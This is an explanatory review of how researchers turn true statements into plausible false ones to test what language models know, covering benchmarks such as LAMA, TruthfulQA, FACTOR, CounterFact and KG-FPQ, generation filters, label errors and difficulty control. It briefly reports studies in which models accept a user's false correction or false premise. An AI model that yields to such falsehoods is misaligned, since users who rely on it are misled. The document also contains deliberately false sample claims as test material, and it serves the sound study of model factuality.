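# Automatically Generated False Claims as Tests of What Language Models Know

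## What a false claim can show about what a model knows

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. In the process it learns facts, or something that behaves like facts. For example, nearly any current model will complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers want to know which facts a given model has learned, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and how easily a mistaken user can mislead it. To find out, they can alter a true statement into a plausible falsehood, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and check whether the model treats the two sentences differently. A short program or another language model can make the alterations, so a tester can produce thousands of pairs with little effort.

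The true sentence is the source statement, and the text collection or database it comes from is the source corpus. The change from Paris to Rome is a perturbation, and the result is a counterfactual claim, or false claim for short. "Counterfactual" here means only "contrary to fact". It doesn't refer to what-if questions about causes, such as whether Paris would have fewer visitors without the tower. Many facts can also be written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris), and swapping the object can then be enough to make a false claim.

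Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these step by step gives the probability of a whole text:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Understanding Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* that a conventional knowledge base stores facts explicitly, while a language model stores them implicitly in its parameters. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Parametric knowledge is what the model can produce or recognise from those weights alone, with no document supplied. Because the weights contain no list of facts to look up, a tester has to infer what the model knows.

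### Four things to do with the pair

The most direct test is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to a true sentence and a false version of it, which is called a likelihood comparison. Suppose that after "The Eiffel Tower is in" a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Rome" 0.002 (invented numbers). The two sentences share every word before the last, so the probabilities of those words cancel, and the true sentence is 300 times as probable as the false one.

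A tester can also ask the model directly whether a claim is true or false, sometimes allowing a third answer for doubt. Pinocchio, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, contains 20,713 questions made from claims in fact-checking datasets, which the model can answer with "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure Enough". GPT-3.5-Turbo, among the strongest models they tested, averaged 47.0% across several prompt styles.

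A false claim can also appear in passing, inside a document or as the premise of a question ("Which Roman bridge is closest to the Eiffel Tower?"). *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) asked seven models directly whether false statements were true, and also presented the same statements in requests from a supposed student or professor for search terms or papers. The models objected less often to the statements in the requests than when asked about them directly, though the gap was small for two Qwen 3.5 models. Across all models and five languages, only 65.3% of replies to the requests contained any pushback. A test can also continue the conversation after the model makes a mistake. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) freeze a conversation at the point where the model first accepts a false correction, then branch off separate follow-ups to see whether the error persists.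 How often a model accepts the correction depends on details such as the placement of a cue, which shifted the rate by 27.3 percentage points in Qwen 3.5 4B.

The remaining option is to use the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a sentence, instead of its answers. A tester can train a small classifier, called a truth probe, to separate true sentences from false ones based on these activations. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, reached an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

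These four can give different results for the same fact. A model may reject "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" when asked about it directly but accept it when a request for hotel tips assumes it.

### Why true statements are not enough

A test of what a model knows needs false statements as well as true ones, even though using only true ones would be simpler, because a program that answers "true" to everything would then score 100%. Real models have come close to doing this. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had models write true sentences from triples, falsify one keyword in each, and then judge both sets. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, flagged only 23.3% of the false sentences. Its overall accuracy was 59.9% on equal numbers of true and false sentences, so it accepted about 96% of the true ones, which would have been its score on a test without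 false sentences.

Having the model reason step by step before answering greatly improved its detection of false sentences, to 58.4%. By the same calculation, its acceptance of true sentences fell from 96% to about 90%. A test made only of true statements would have shown only the decline.

Testing only false statements would be no better, because models can also be biased towards answering "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) rephrased two-label questions about legal texts as yes/no questions. In English, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by between 31% and 203% across five models. Four of the five also answered "no" more often when the question was "Do you disagree…?", where "no" means agreement. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's apparent credulity may therefore be a bias towards "no", because Kadotani and colleagues asked whether a sentence contained misinformation,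 and answering "no" meant accepting the sentence.

A tester cannot safely skip the verdicts and treat a high probability for a true statement as a sign of knowledge, because the probability of a text also reflects its style and how common its words are. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection to perplexity, the usual measure of how improbable a text is for a model. In *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), ranking a mixed set of true and false statements by raw likelihood gave an AUC of 0.725 in English and 0.550 in Hindi, the latter barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The paper's own score compares the likelihood of the same claim under a description of factual statements and under a description of non-factual ones, and it reached 0.778 in English and 0.581 in Hindi.

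A statement can also be contrasted with its own false version. The two sentences share most of their wording, so most of the effect of style cancels out, but the difference between the swapped words remains. If "Paris" is simply a more common word than "Rome", the test somewhat overstates what the model knows.

### Why open questions are not enough either

Muhlgay and colleagues object to letting the model write freely and checking what it writes, because this samples the facts the model tends to mention. Common facts appear often and rare ones hardly at all, so their benchmark, FACTOR, starts from true sentences that the tester picks in advance and pairs them with false variants.

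There is a second problem, which is that a model can fail to produce an answer it could have recognised. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge with this in mind. Take a question $q$, and let $\Omega$ be all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$. Let $S$ be any method that uses the model to score an answer. The degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

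$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{I}\big(S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\big)$$

If "Paris" scores higher than "Rome" and "Madrid" but lower than "Lyon", $K_q$ is two thirds. Knowledge in this sense depends on the scoring method. The score may be the probability the model assigns to the answer, its output when asked whether the answer is correct, or the output of a probe on its activations.

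The experiment used about 1,700 questions on facts that are hard to guess, such as who married whom or which label released a singer's records. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three open models, and for 56% of the questions every answer was wrong. They then added the true answer to the candidates by hand. In 9% of the questions, a probe on the model's activations scored the true answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Anyone who had read only the model's answers would have concluded that it did not know. Failure on an open question is therefore weak evidence of ignorance, although the definition doesn't settle whether what a probe can extract is quite what the model "knows".

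### Two earlier tests

The first tests of factual recall did not use deliberately false claims. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They took triples such as (Dante, born in, Florence), fitted them into hand-written templates and blanked out the object, giving "Dante was born in ___". They count a model as knowing a fact if it predicts the missing word. The largest version of BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in blanks, ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates for 32.3% of the facts from Wikidata, a public database of triples. Always guessing the most frequent object for each relation would have scored 22.0%. On one-to-one relations such as "capital of", BERT scored 74.5%.

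Petroni and colleagues treated such scores as a lower bound, since a different template might have drawn out the answer. They also warned that BERT might answer correctly only because it had learned which names occur together. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) inserted a negation into the LAMA sentences or put a misleading word in front of them. Its subtitle, *Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly*, illustrates the errors that resulted. Fill-in-the-blank tests also suit newer models less well, because these models predict the next token, whereas BERT could use the words on both sides of the blank. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) notes that the format can underestimate what newer models recall, and describes more recent datasets that use questions instead.

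In a sense, LAMA did contain thousands of false claims per fact, because every wrong word in the candidate list makes one. Most are implausible, like "Dante was born in Tuesday", and test very little. The later methods concentrate on the few wrong answers that somebody might believe.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models with 817 questions in 38 categories, each aimed at a popular misconception, for example about what happens if you smash a mirror or crack your knuckles a lot. Lin and colleagues tried candidate questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used that experience to write another 380, which they didn't test. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models tended to do worse. On the mirror question, a small GPT-3 gave a true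 but useless answer, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call such false answers imitative falsehoods. The training text contains them, so a model that imitates the text better is more likely to repeat them. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models come near the human baseline on a two-choice version that Lin and colleagues released in 2025.

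A generated false claim, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, tests whether a model knows the fact at all. Hardly anyone has ever written that claim, so the model has no popular error to imitate. TruthfulQA instead tests whether a model gives the true answer rather than a well-known false one. It also counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score without knowing anything (Lin and colleagues score informativeness separately for this reason). People had to write every TruthfulQA question, but false claims can be generated automatically. *Encyclo-K* (2025), for example, uses the language model DeepSeek-R1 to turn correct textbook statements into deceptive false ones by swapping concepts, reversing causes or falsifying details.

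### What else could explain a right answer

The method depends on the inference that a model knows a fact if it separates the true version from the false one. But there are at least three ways a model could separate them without knowing the fact.

The wording of a claim may reveal that it is false. Namjoo and colleagues took the two-choice TruthfulQA and computed six features of each answer, including its length and its numbers of negations and hedging words. A simple classifier given only these features, without the question, labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly. Most of its accuracy came from negation, which makes sense because the true answer to a question about a myth is often that nothing happens. Researchers call a feature like this an artifact, and a language model that generates thousands of false claims can easily introduce artifacts of its own.

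A test item may also be answerable without knowing the fact. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) imagine a quiz contestant who correctly says that the actor Jean Marais spoke French, but then says that Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, spoke Italian. The contestant was guessing from the names, and to a good extent BERT was too. Poerner and colleagues removed the LAMA items whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch, and then those where a person's name suggests the answer. The smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. The drop doesn't seem to come just from losing well-known facts, because a variant of the model that received a learned code for each person or thing in place of the name lost less than one point when the same items were removed. Generated false claims have the same problem, since a model can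 reject "The Apple Watch is a Nokia product" from the product's name without knowing who makes it.

The last rival explanation for a model's success is that it remembers the source sentence. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) distinguishes knowing that Paris is the capital of France, which a model can use in any phrasing, from remembering the exact string "Paris is the capital of France". Likelihood comparisons seem especially vulnerable to this problem. If the source statement appeared word for word in the training data (one form of leakage), it has an advantage over any altered version, even if the model can't use the fact in any other way.

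The natural check is to reword both sentences and test again. Haller and colleagues did something like this to the statements on which their probes had scored 0.96 or better, adding typos, scrambling the word order and translating into French and Spanish. The less the text resembled typical training data, the worse the probes separated true statements from false ones, even though they were trained afresh on the altered sentences. Haller and colleagues conclude that the knowledge itself is shallow and tied to surface form. That conclusion may be too strong for the typos, since a model might just process a garbled sentence poorly. This explanation is less plausible for a clean French translation, at least if the model handles French well.

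## How true statements are turned into false ones

There are two main ways to make a false claim automatically. A program can take a triple, swap its object for another and turn the result into a sentence, or a language model can rewrite a true sentence so that it becomes false. Swapping takes little work and keeps the true and false versions almost identical, but it only works for facts that fit in a triple. Rewriting works on nearly any factual sentence, but the model may fail to make the sentence false, so testers usually add filters, human checks or both.

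### Swapping part of a triple

A program can turn a true triple $(s,r,o)$, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris), into a false one by replacing $o$ with another object of the same type. An easy way to find candidates is to collect the objects of every other triple with the same relation. For "located in" these are all places, so the program won't produce nonsense like "The Eiffel Tower is in Tuesday". The program picks a candidate at random, checks that it isn't $o$, and puts it into a sentence template such as "[subject] is in [object]". Filling the same template with the original object gives the true version.

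*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) applies this recipe to Known-Facts, a collection of about 1,200 true records. Wu and Wei (2026) apply it to up to a million statements covering 37 Wikidata relations in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. For example, they turn the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" into a false one by replacing "United States Army" with "United States Marine Corps". They always choose a replacement that is the true answer for somebody else, so "Marine Corps" also appears in true statements and isn't in itself a sign of falsehood.

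Templates can produce odd sentences. CounterFact, a dataset for testing edits to a model's knowledge, contains the claim "Charles Alfred Pillsbury expired at Berlin" (he died in Minneapolis). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes CounterFact as 21,919 records adapted from Wikidata and an earlier set of templates called ParaRel. The strange wording largely cancels out in a likelihood comparison, but it could matter when a tester asks the model whether the claim is true, since the model might reject the sentence for its style.

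A language model can write the sentences instead. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) sampled 500 triples from Wikidata and made four false versions of each, two with a new subject and two with a new object. Gemini 2.5 Flash then turned all 2,500 triples into sentences in eight languages. Templates would have been awkward because in many of these languages the words around a name change with its gender or number. Kadotani and colleagues had models write both the true and the false sentences, and told them to make the false ones believable, as in changing a man's birthplace from Scotland to Ireland. The researchers checked 100 sentences of each kind by hand and found that 99% of each were true or false as intended.

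A tester can also take the wrong answers from an existing exam. *Pushback in a Haystack* uses fill-in-the-blank multiple-choice questions, such as one about how many years pass between increases in sunspots. Putting each of the four options into the blank gives one true statement and three false ones. The 1,756 questions, each in five languages, yield 35,120 statements. Wrong options from an exam are probably more believable than randomly chosen ones, but the method only works where a suitable exam exists.

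### Rewriting a sentence with a language model

Many facts in an encyclopedia article don't fit neatly into a triple, so FACTOR, the benchmark by Muhlgay and colleagues, starts from ordinary text. Each item consists of the opening of a document, the sentence that actually comes next, and three false alternatives to that sentence. The largest of FACTOR's three sets has 2,994 items from Wikipedia, and the others use Reuters news articles and experts' answers to questions.

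The program first picks one sentence from each document, skipping headlines and sentences of fewer than ten words. Everything before that sentence becomes the context. Simple language tools then identify which kinds of error the sentence allows. Nouns allow entity errors, pronouns allow coreference errors, dates and places allow circumstance errors, verbs allow predicate errors, and words from a fixed list of causal and temporal connectives allow link errors.

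Muhlgay and colleagues illustrate the five types with a passage about a judge named Donne, who became the first Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1982. The sentence to alter begins "After completing his term, he became" and then gives his new post (Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu) and the year (1985).

| Error type | What changes | Altered wording |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | a person or thing | he became the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1985 |
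| Predicate | what someone did | he declined the position of Chief Justice |
| Circumstance | time, place or manner | in 1987 |
| Coreference | whom a pronoun refers to | after completing her term, she became |
| Link | how two events are connected | before completing his term |

These alterations differ in how well they test knowledge. To reject 1987, a model needs to know when Donne took the job. The entity error is easier to reject, because the passage has already said that Donne held the Cook Islands post, and it would be odd to be appointed to the same office again after finishing a term. If the article has called Donne "he" up to this point, a model can reject the coreference error without knowing anything about Donne.

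InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI, wrote the alterations. Each error type has its own prompt, which includes worked examples and asks for several alterations at once, because this gave more variety than asking for one at a time. The model also has to plan each edit before making it, which encourages small changes. In one worked example, the plan is to change "Pet Shop Boys" to "Depeche Mode", and the full altered sentence about who remixed a Madonna song follows. Some of the worked examples are weak. In one, the only change is from "known" to "unfamiliar" in a description of the Pet Shop Boys, which is closer to a bad opinion than a false fact.

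Two filters then remove bad candidates. The first uses an inference model, which reads two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Let $c^+$ be the original sentence, $c$ the altered one and $t_{\text{near}}$ the last part of the text before them. A candidate passes if

$$p_{\text{NLI}}\big(\text{contradiction}\mid[t_{\text{near}};c^+],[t_{\text{near}};c]\big)>0.6$$

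For coreference errors the threshold is only 0.3, because 0.6 would have removed 87.5% of them. Even the lower threshold removed 75%.

The other filter checks fluency with GPT-2 Small, a very small model from 2019. With $|c|$ as the number of tokens in $c$, a candidate passes if

$$\frac{\log p(c)}{|c|}>\frac{\log p(c^+)}{|c^+|}-0.2$$

With natural logarithms, this means the altered statement's geometric mean probability per token must be more than about 82% of the original's. The filter therefore also removes some grammatical alterations to which GPT-2 assigns too low a probability, which probably makes the remaining ones more believable.

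Muhlgay and colleagues set both thresholds using just 40 samples they had labelled by hand. On those samples, 96% of the candidates that passed the contradiction filter were contradictions. The fluency filter had a lower precision of 78%.

Finally, the program chooses three alterations for each item, with different error types where possible. Some types are still much more common than others. Of the alterations that Muhlgay and colleagues examined in the Wikipedia set, 42.8% were entity errors, 25.4% predicate errors and 24.2% circumstance errors. Coreference and link errors together made up less than 8%.

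### What FACTOR's audit found

Muhlgay and colleagues checked 414 alterations from the Wikipedia set by hand. They judged 97.6% to be false, 94.0% fluent and 87.4% self-consistent. The mean edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into the other, presumably counted in words) was 2.3. The results for the news set were similar. Alterations of the experts' answers had a larger edit distance, 4.0, and only 83.8% were self-consistent.

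The 97.6% figure applies to single alterations, and each question contains three. If the errors are independent, about 7% of questions contain at least one alternative that isn't false ($1-0.976^3\approx0.07$). This estimate is rough because it rests on only about ten bad alterations.

Self-inconsistency is more common and affects about one alteration in eight. Muhlgay and colleagues give the example of a couple who "got married in 2010 and divorced in 2017". Changing 2017 to 2009 makes the sentence false, but a reader can reject the new version without knowing the couple, because nobody can divorce before marrying. A model that has learned that marriage comes before divorce will tend to give the altered sentence a low probability, and the test will count this as knowledge of when the couple divorced.

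By the same calculation as before, about a third of the questions contain at least one alternative of this kind. A model that knew none of the facts but could eliminate every inconsistent alternative before guessing would still score only about 28.6%, compared with 25% from guessing alone. The difference hardly matters when comparing a good model with a bad one, but it could mislead someone who takes any score above 25% as evidence of knowledge.

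### When the "false" claim is true

Swapping the object of a true statement for a different one doesn't always make the statement false, because the new object may also be correct. In one CounterFact record, the twin city of Wellington is Sydney, and in the false version it is Sheffield. But Wellington has several twin cities, including Beijing, so the "false" claim would have been true if the program had drawn Beijing.

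One solution is to use only relations that allow a single answer. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) keeps only combinations of subject and relation that have one correct object or a clear main one. This allows "capital of", for example, but excludes "has child". The restriction narrows the range of facts the test covers, and many relations that look safe still have exceptions. Wu and Wei's relations, for instance, include political party membership, and politicians change parties.

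*How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) also keeps one claim for each combination of subject and relation, but does so by removing the others. This prevents repetition, but it doesn't make the removed claims false. If a dataset keeps Sydney and drops Beijing, Beijing may even look like a safer replacement, because the dataset no longer lists it as a correct answer.

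Park and colleagues check each altered triple against Wikidata and draw another replacement if the triple is already there. Wikidata is incomplete, so a missing triple may still be true, and the check doesn't quite guarantee that the claims are false, although they say it does. A replacement chosen at random from a huge number of entities is very unlikely to produce a true claim. The risk is higher when the program deliberately looks for a plausible replacement.

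The substituted word can also be ambiguous. In a CounterFact record about Andreas Ivanschitz, an Austrian footballer, the true answer is "soccer" and the supposedly false one is "football". The record lists Tom Brady among the people for whom "football" is correct, so the word evidently means American football. The program did swap one sport for another, but most of the world calls soccer "football". A model that prefers "Andreas Ivanschitz professionally plays the sport football" therefore loses a point for a sentence that most English speakers outside North America would call true.

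A database lookup wouldn't catch this mistake, because the two sports have separate entries. It can also miss errors that arise when one place contains another. If the database gives a man's birthplace as Scotland and the program changes this to the United Kingdom, the new triple may well be absent from the database even though the claim is true.

Other claims are false when the program makes them and become true later. CounterFact, which dates from 2022, changes "Robert William Muench is a bishop" to say that he is a pope, which is still false. The same swap applied in 2022 to Robert Prevost, then a bishop in Peru, would have produced a claim that became true in May 2025. Park and colleagues' copy of Wikidata ends in September 2024, so their check would also have accepted the claim as false. A test with such a claim penalises models for having newer training data. Putting a date in the sentence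 would avoid this, but it would also slightly change the fact being tested.

Finally, a claim can conflict with its source, or go beyond it, without being false. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) studies systems that answer from retrieved documents, and one of its prompts asks for a claim that contradicts "or is not supported by" a reference text. If a text about the Eiffel Tower doesn't give its height, the claim that it is about 330 metres tall isn't supported by the text, though it is true. This is acceptable when testing whether a system keeps to its documents, but a test of parametric knowledge would penalize a model for correctly judging the claim true. FACTOR has a milder form of this problem because its inference filter compares each alteration with the original sentence, not with the facts. If Wikipedia has a date wrong, the alteration may happen to correct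 it.

Some tests avoid the problem by counting an answer as correct if it follows from the altered documents, even when it is false in the world. *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces connected facts in a table, a text and a set of triples, always with something of the same category. For example, a table may give London as the capital of France, and a text about London may then place it in the USA. A model that relies on its parametric knowledge therefore gets the answer wrong.

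### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that a test has 1,000 claims, each marked true or false, and that 30 of the labels are wrong. A model that judges every claim correctly will disagree with those 30 labels, so it scores 97%. More generally, let $a$ be the share of claims that a model judges correctly and $e$ the share of wrong labels. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels, its expected score is

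$$\text{score}=a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

If 3% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time scores about 92.3%, and one that is right 99% of the time scores about 96.1%. On 1,000 claims, the better model makes 10 real mistakes but appears to make about 39, and roughly three quarters of those come from wrong labels. A score well above 97% would be suspicious because it would mean that the model's answers match many of the wrong labels, perhaps because it was trained on the test or makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the claims.

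The same reasoning applies to a multiple-choice test such as FACTOR. If 7% of its questions have a second true answer, and a perfect model picks each of the two half the time, the model will score about 96.5%. This limit did not matter in practice in 2023, when the best model that Muhlgay and colleagues tried scored 58.0% on the Wikipedia set. It could account for most of the errors made by a model that scores near the top of the scale.

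### Generators from 2025 and 2026

Newer generators use stronger models and a wider range of errors. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) makes false answers to test automatic fact-checking methods. A language model first paraphrases the correct answer. It then lists the factual details, sets aside any that also appear in the question, ranks the rest by importance and sorts them into four groups. Changing one group after another produces four increasingly false answers. Setting aside the details that appear in the question is a useful precaution, because a model could spot a change to one of them just by rereading the question.

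*From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) builds the dataset MisFactQA by splitting statements from existing questions and answers into triples, altering the triples and working the resulting false claims into new questions, with help from GPT-4o. Some of the questions contain a single false premise, others contradict themselves, and the most complex combine several errors. The contradictory questions make deliberate use of self-inconsistency, which is a flaw in FACTOR. But they measure whether a model detects a conflict in the question, which it can do without knowing the facts.

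The generators differ most in how they check their output. *Beyond Translation* (2025), which covers several languages, uses a single prompt to ask the model for a false claim, an assessment of how factual the claim is, and a rating of its quality from 1 to 5. This takes little extra work, but a model that mistakes a true claim for a false one will probably repeat the mistake when it assesses the claim. MisFactQA has much stronger protection, with an automatic filter followed by two people who independently check the whole dataset. Checking only a sample gives intermediate protection. A review of 200 altered textbook statements from *Encyclo-K* found that all were false, although the model's explanation of the error was wrong in five cases.

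Long scientific answers seem much harder to falsify well. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026) took popular answers from AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum, and had the open model Gemma 2 27B alter them in two ways. In a negation, "a very small chance" that DNA gets copied wrongly becomes "no chance". In a replacement, the model picks a technical term that doesn't appear in the question and changes every reference to the same thing in the answer, for example from DNA to RNA. An inference model then removes replacements that are only synonyms, a check that the football record lacked.

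Human annotators then accepted 58% of the negations and 57% of the replacements in a batch of 400. These rates are not directly comparable with FACTOR's 97.6%, which is the share of alterations that were false after filtering. Wang and colleagues also required an altered answer to be coherent and relevant, and the altered words to be marked precisely, so some of the rejected answers may well have been false. Their finished dataset contains only the 1,001 answers that passed.

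Even human checks leave some doubt. Three of Wang and colleagues' annotators judged the same 100 answers, and pairs of them agreed 72.56% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of consistent judgement. But two people who each accepted 57% of the answers at random would agree about 51% of the time, so the agreement beyond chance seems moderate at best.

A reviewer may also have no reliable source to check a claim against. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write false premises in seven categories, such as false attributions, events and causes. All 300 premises in the dataset were manually reviewed, and each had to contain an objectively false claim that could be verified. One example in the "false data" category is a request to explain why GPT-4 reached 10 trillion parameters. The claim is very probably false, but OpenAI gave no parameter count when it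 released GPT-4, so the reviewer had no official figure to compare it with.

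## Controlling how hard the false claims are

A model that rejects 95% of false claims may know a great deal or very little, depending on how hard the claims are. It can reject "The Eiffel Tower is in a teacup" without knowing where the tower is, because towers don't fit in teacups. To reject "The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon", it needs to know which city the tower is in, or at least that the city isn't Lyon.

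### Rare facts and close falsehoods

A claim can be hard because few texts mention the fact, or because the falsehood is close to the truth. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model has to pick the true sentence from each pair, so that guessing would score 50%, and gets these (invented) scores:

| | Far falsehood | Close falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Famous fact | 99% | 90% |
| Rare fact | 88% | 60% |

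Suppose the tester writes close falsehoods by hand for the famous facts but uses random swaps for the rare ones. The model scores 90% on the famous facts and 88% on the rare ones, so it seems to know both about equally well. With close falsehoods for both, the scores would be 90% and 60%. The overall score also depends on the choice of falsehoods. With equal numbers of famous and rare facts, it is 93.5% if all the falsehoods are far from the truth and 75% if they are all close.

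### Ways to set the difficulty

The simplest control is to replace a thing with another of the same type, such as one city with another. *From Guidelines to Guarantees* (2025) has a formal rule for this in its test, which is built from guidelines on childhood illness. If the answer is a treatment, a program draws three wrong options at random from the treatments for any illness in the same age range. As written, the rule doesn't exclude other correct treatments for the same illness.

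Distance in a knowledge graph gives finer control. A knowledge graph arranges triples as a network, with things as points and relations as links between them. *HiddenPathQA* (2026) takes wrong answers of the right type from within three links in Wikidata, on the grounds that a model might produce these as near misses. *KNIGHT* (Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) instead makes a question harder by chaining more links together. This increases the number of facts a model has to combine, whether or not the wrong answers are close.

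Changing only the wrong options can make a multiple-choice test much harder. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) kept the questions and correct answers of six medical tests and had DeepSeek V3 write new wrong options. To guide it, a program followed links in a medical knowledge graph from the terms in each question to related terms, avoiding the answer. DeepSeek V3's own average accuracy fell from 67.0% to 56.9%, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 71.5% to 61.2%. Most of DeepSeek's drop didn't depend on the graph, since options written without it lowered the score to 59.0%. On the hardest of the six tests, the new options made the questions easier, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 30.0% to 36.8%, evidently because the original wrong options were better than DeepSeek's.

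For numbers, the tester can vary the size of the change. The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall. A model can reject "3 metres" without the exact figure, but "350 metres" is much harder to reject. A small change may also produce a claim that is outdated rather than clearly false, since "324 metres" was correct until the tower got a new antenna in 2022. The right size of change also depends on the quantity. Moving the tower's opening from 1889 to 1989 changes the number by only about 5%, but hardly anyone would believe it. NumPert, a test based on fact-checking claims, makes controlled changes of this kind.

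Testers can control how rare a fact is by choosing a more or less popular subject. They can estimate popularity from page views or from the number of links the subject has in a knowledge graph. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* compares two existing groups, a set of 601 people whose biographies a model has to write and a subset of 198 who are less well known.

Şakiroğlu, Güvenir and Kaya (2026), in *Generating Multiple-Choice Knowledge Questions with Interpretable Difficulty Estimation using Knowledge Graphs*, checked several of these controls against human errors. They generated 156 questions, collected about 38 answers to each, and tried to predict the share of wrong answers from nine features. Their first full model explained 52% of the variation. The most useful feature compared how close the wrong options and the correct answer were in meaning to the question. The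 number of links added little, but this is weak evidence against popularity as a control because almost nothing in the test was obscure. All the answers came from the 40 most connected things in a graph of Wikipedia's 100 most popular articles.

One question that 97.5% of people got wrong had two valid answers, and most people preferred the one marked wrong. A tester who selected only the hardest questions would have kept this flawed question.

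### KG-FPQ: one fact, six falsehoods

*KG-FPQ* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) varies how close a false claim is to the truth while keeping the underlying fact the same. It takes 14,860 true triples about art, people and places from a cleaned subset of Wikidata and makes six false versions of each. Each false triple is then turned into two questions, about 178,000 in total.

The true triple in their main example is (John Lennon, place of death, New York City). The closest kind of replacement object is near Lennon in the graph and belongs to the same category, or concept, as New York City. Liverpool fits because it is a city linked to Lennon by a different relation. One of the most distant kinds, such as the *Mona Lisa*, is neither near Lennon nor a city. The other versions combine nearness and category differently, or choose an object by whether it shares a relation with the original one.

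"Near" loosely covers replacements up to five links from the subject. Among the closest kind of replacements, 40% of those about art are one link away, compared with only 5% of those about places. Most models were more accurate when there were more links between the replacement and the subject.

The yes/no format asks "Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?", and the open format asks "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?", which presupposes that he died there. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the questions from the true triples, a program substituted the false objects, and the researchers reviewed the results. Before using a false version, they asked the model being tested the true yes/no question ("Did John Lennon die in New York City?") and continued only if it answered "Yes". They asked each question three times and took the majority answer. A fine-tuned Llama 3 8B judged the answers to the open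 questions and agreed with human labels 93% of the time.

The table gives the average percentage of false questions that the models handled correctly. The yes/no test covered ten models, all now old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and eight open models with 6 to 14 billion parameters from the ChatGLM3, Baichuan2, Qwen1.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The open-format test covered only the open models.

| Replacement object | Yes/no: art | People | Places | Open: art | People | Places |
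|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, same concept | 69.8 | 63.0 | 75.1 | 48.0 | 47.6 | 54.5 |
| Near, different concept | 82.9 | 75.1 | 86.2 | 48.2 | 56.4 | 61.8 |
| Not near, same concept | 78.1 | 76.3 | 84.2 | 52.9 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| Not near, different concept | 87.9 | 85.2 | 94.5 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 67.8 |
| Not near, same relation | 73.8 | 81.0 | 89.5 | 49.0 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
| Not near, different relation | 86.7 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 55.0 | 65.6 | 67.9 |

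The replacements that are near and of the same concept are the hardest in every column. For yes/no questions about art, changing only the false object moves the average from 69.8% to 87.9%, although the underlying facts are the same. Among replacements that aren't near, sharing a relation is harder than sharing a concept for art, and easier for people and places. (The paper's text has this the wrong way round.)

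The open format is harder than the yes/no format even when the comparison excludes the GPT models, which weren't tested on the open format. In the hardest row for art, the eight open models average 66.3% on the yes/no questions and 48.0% on the open-format questions.

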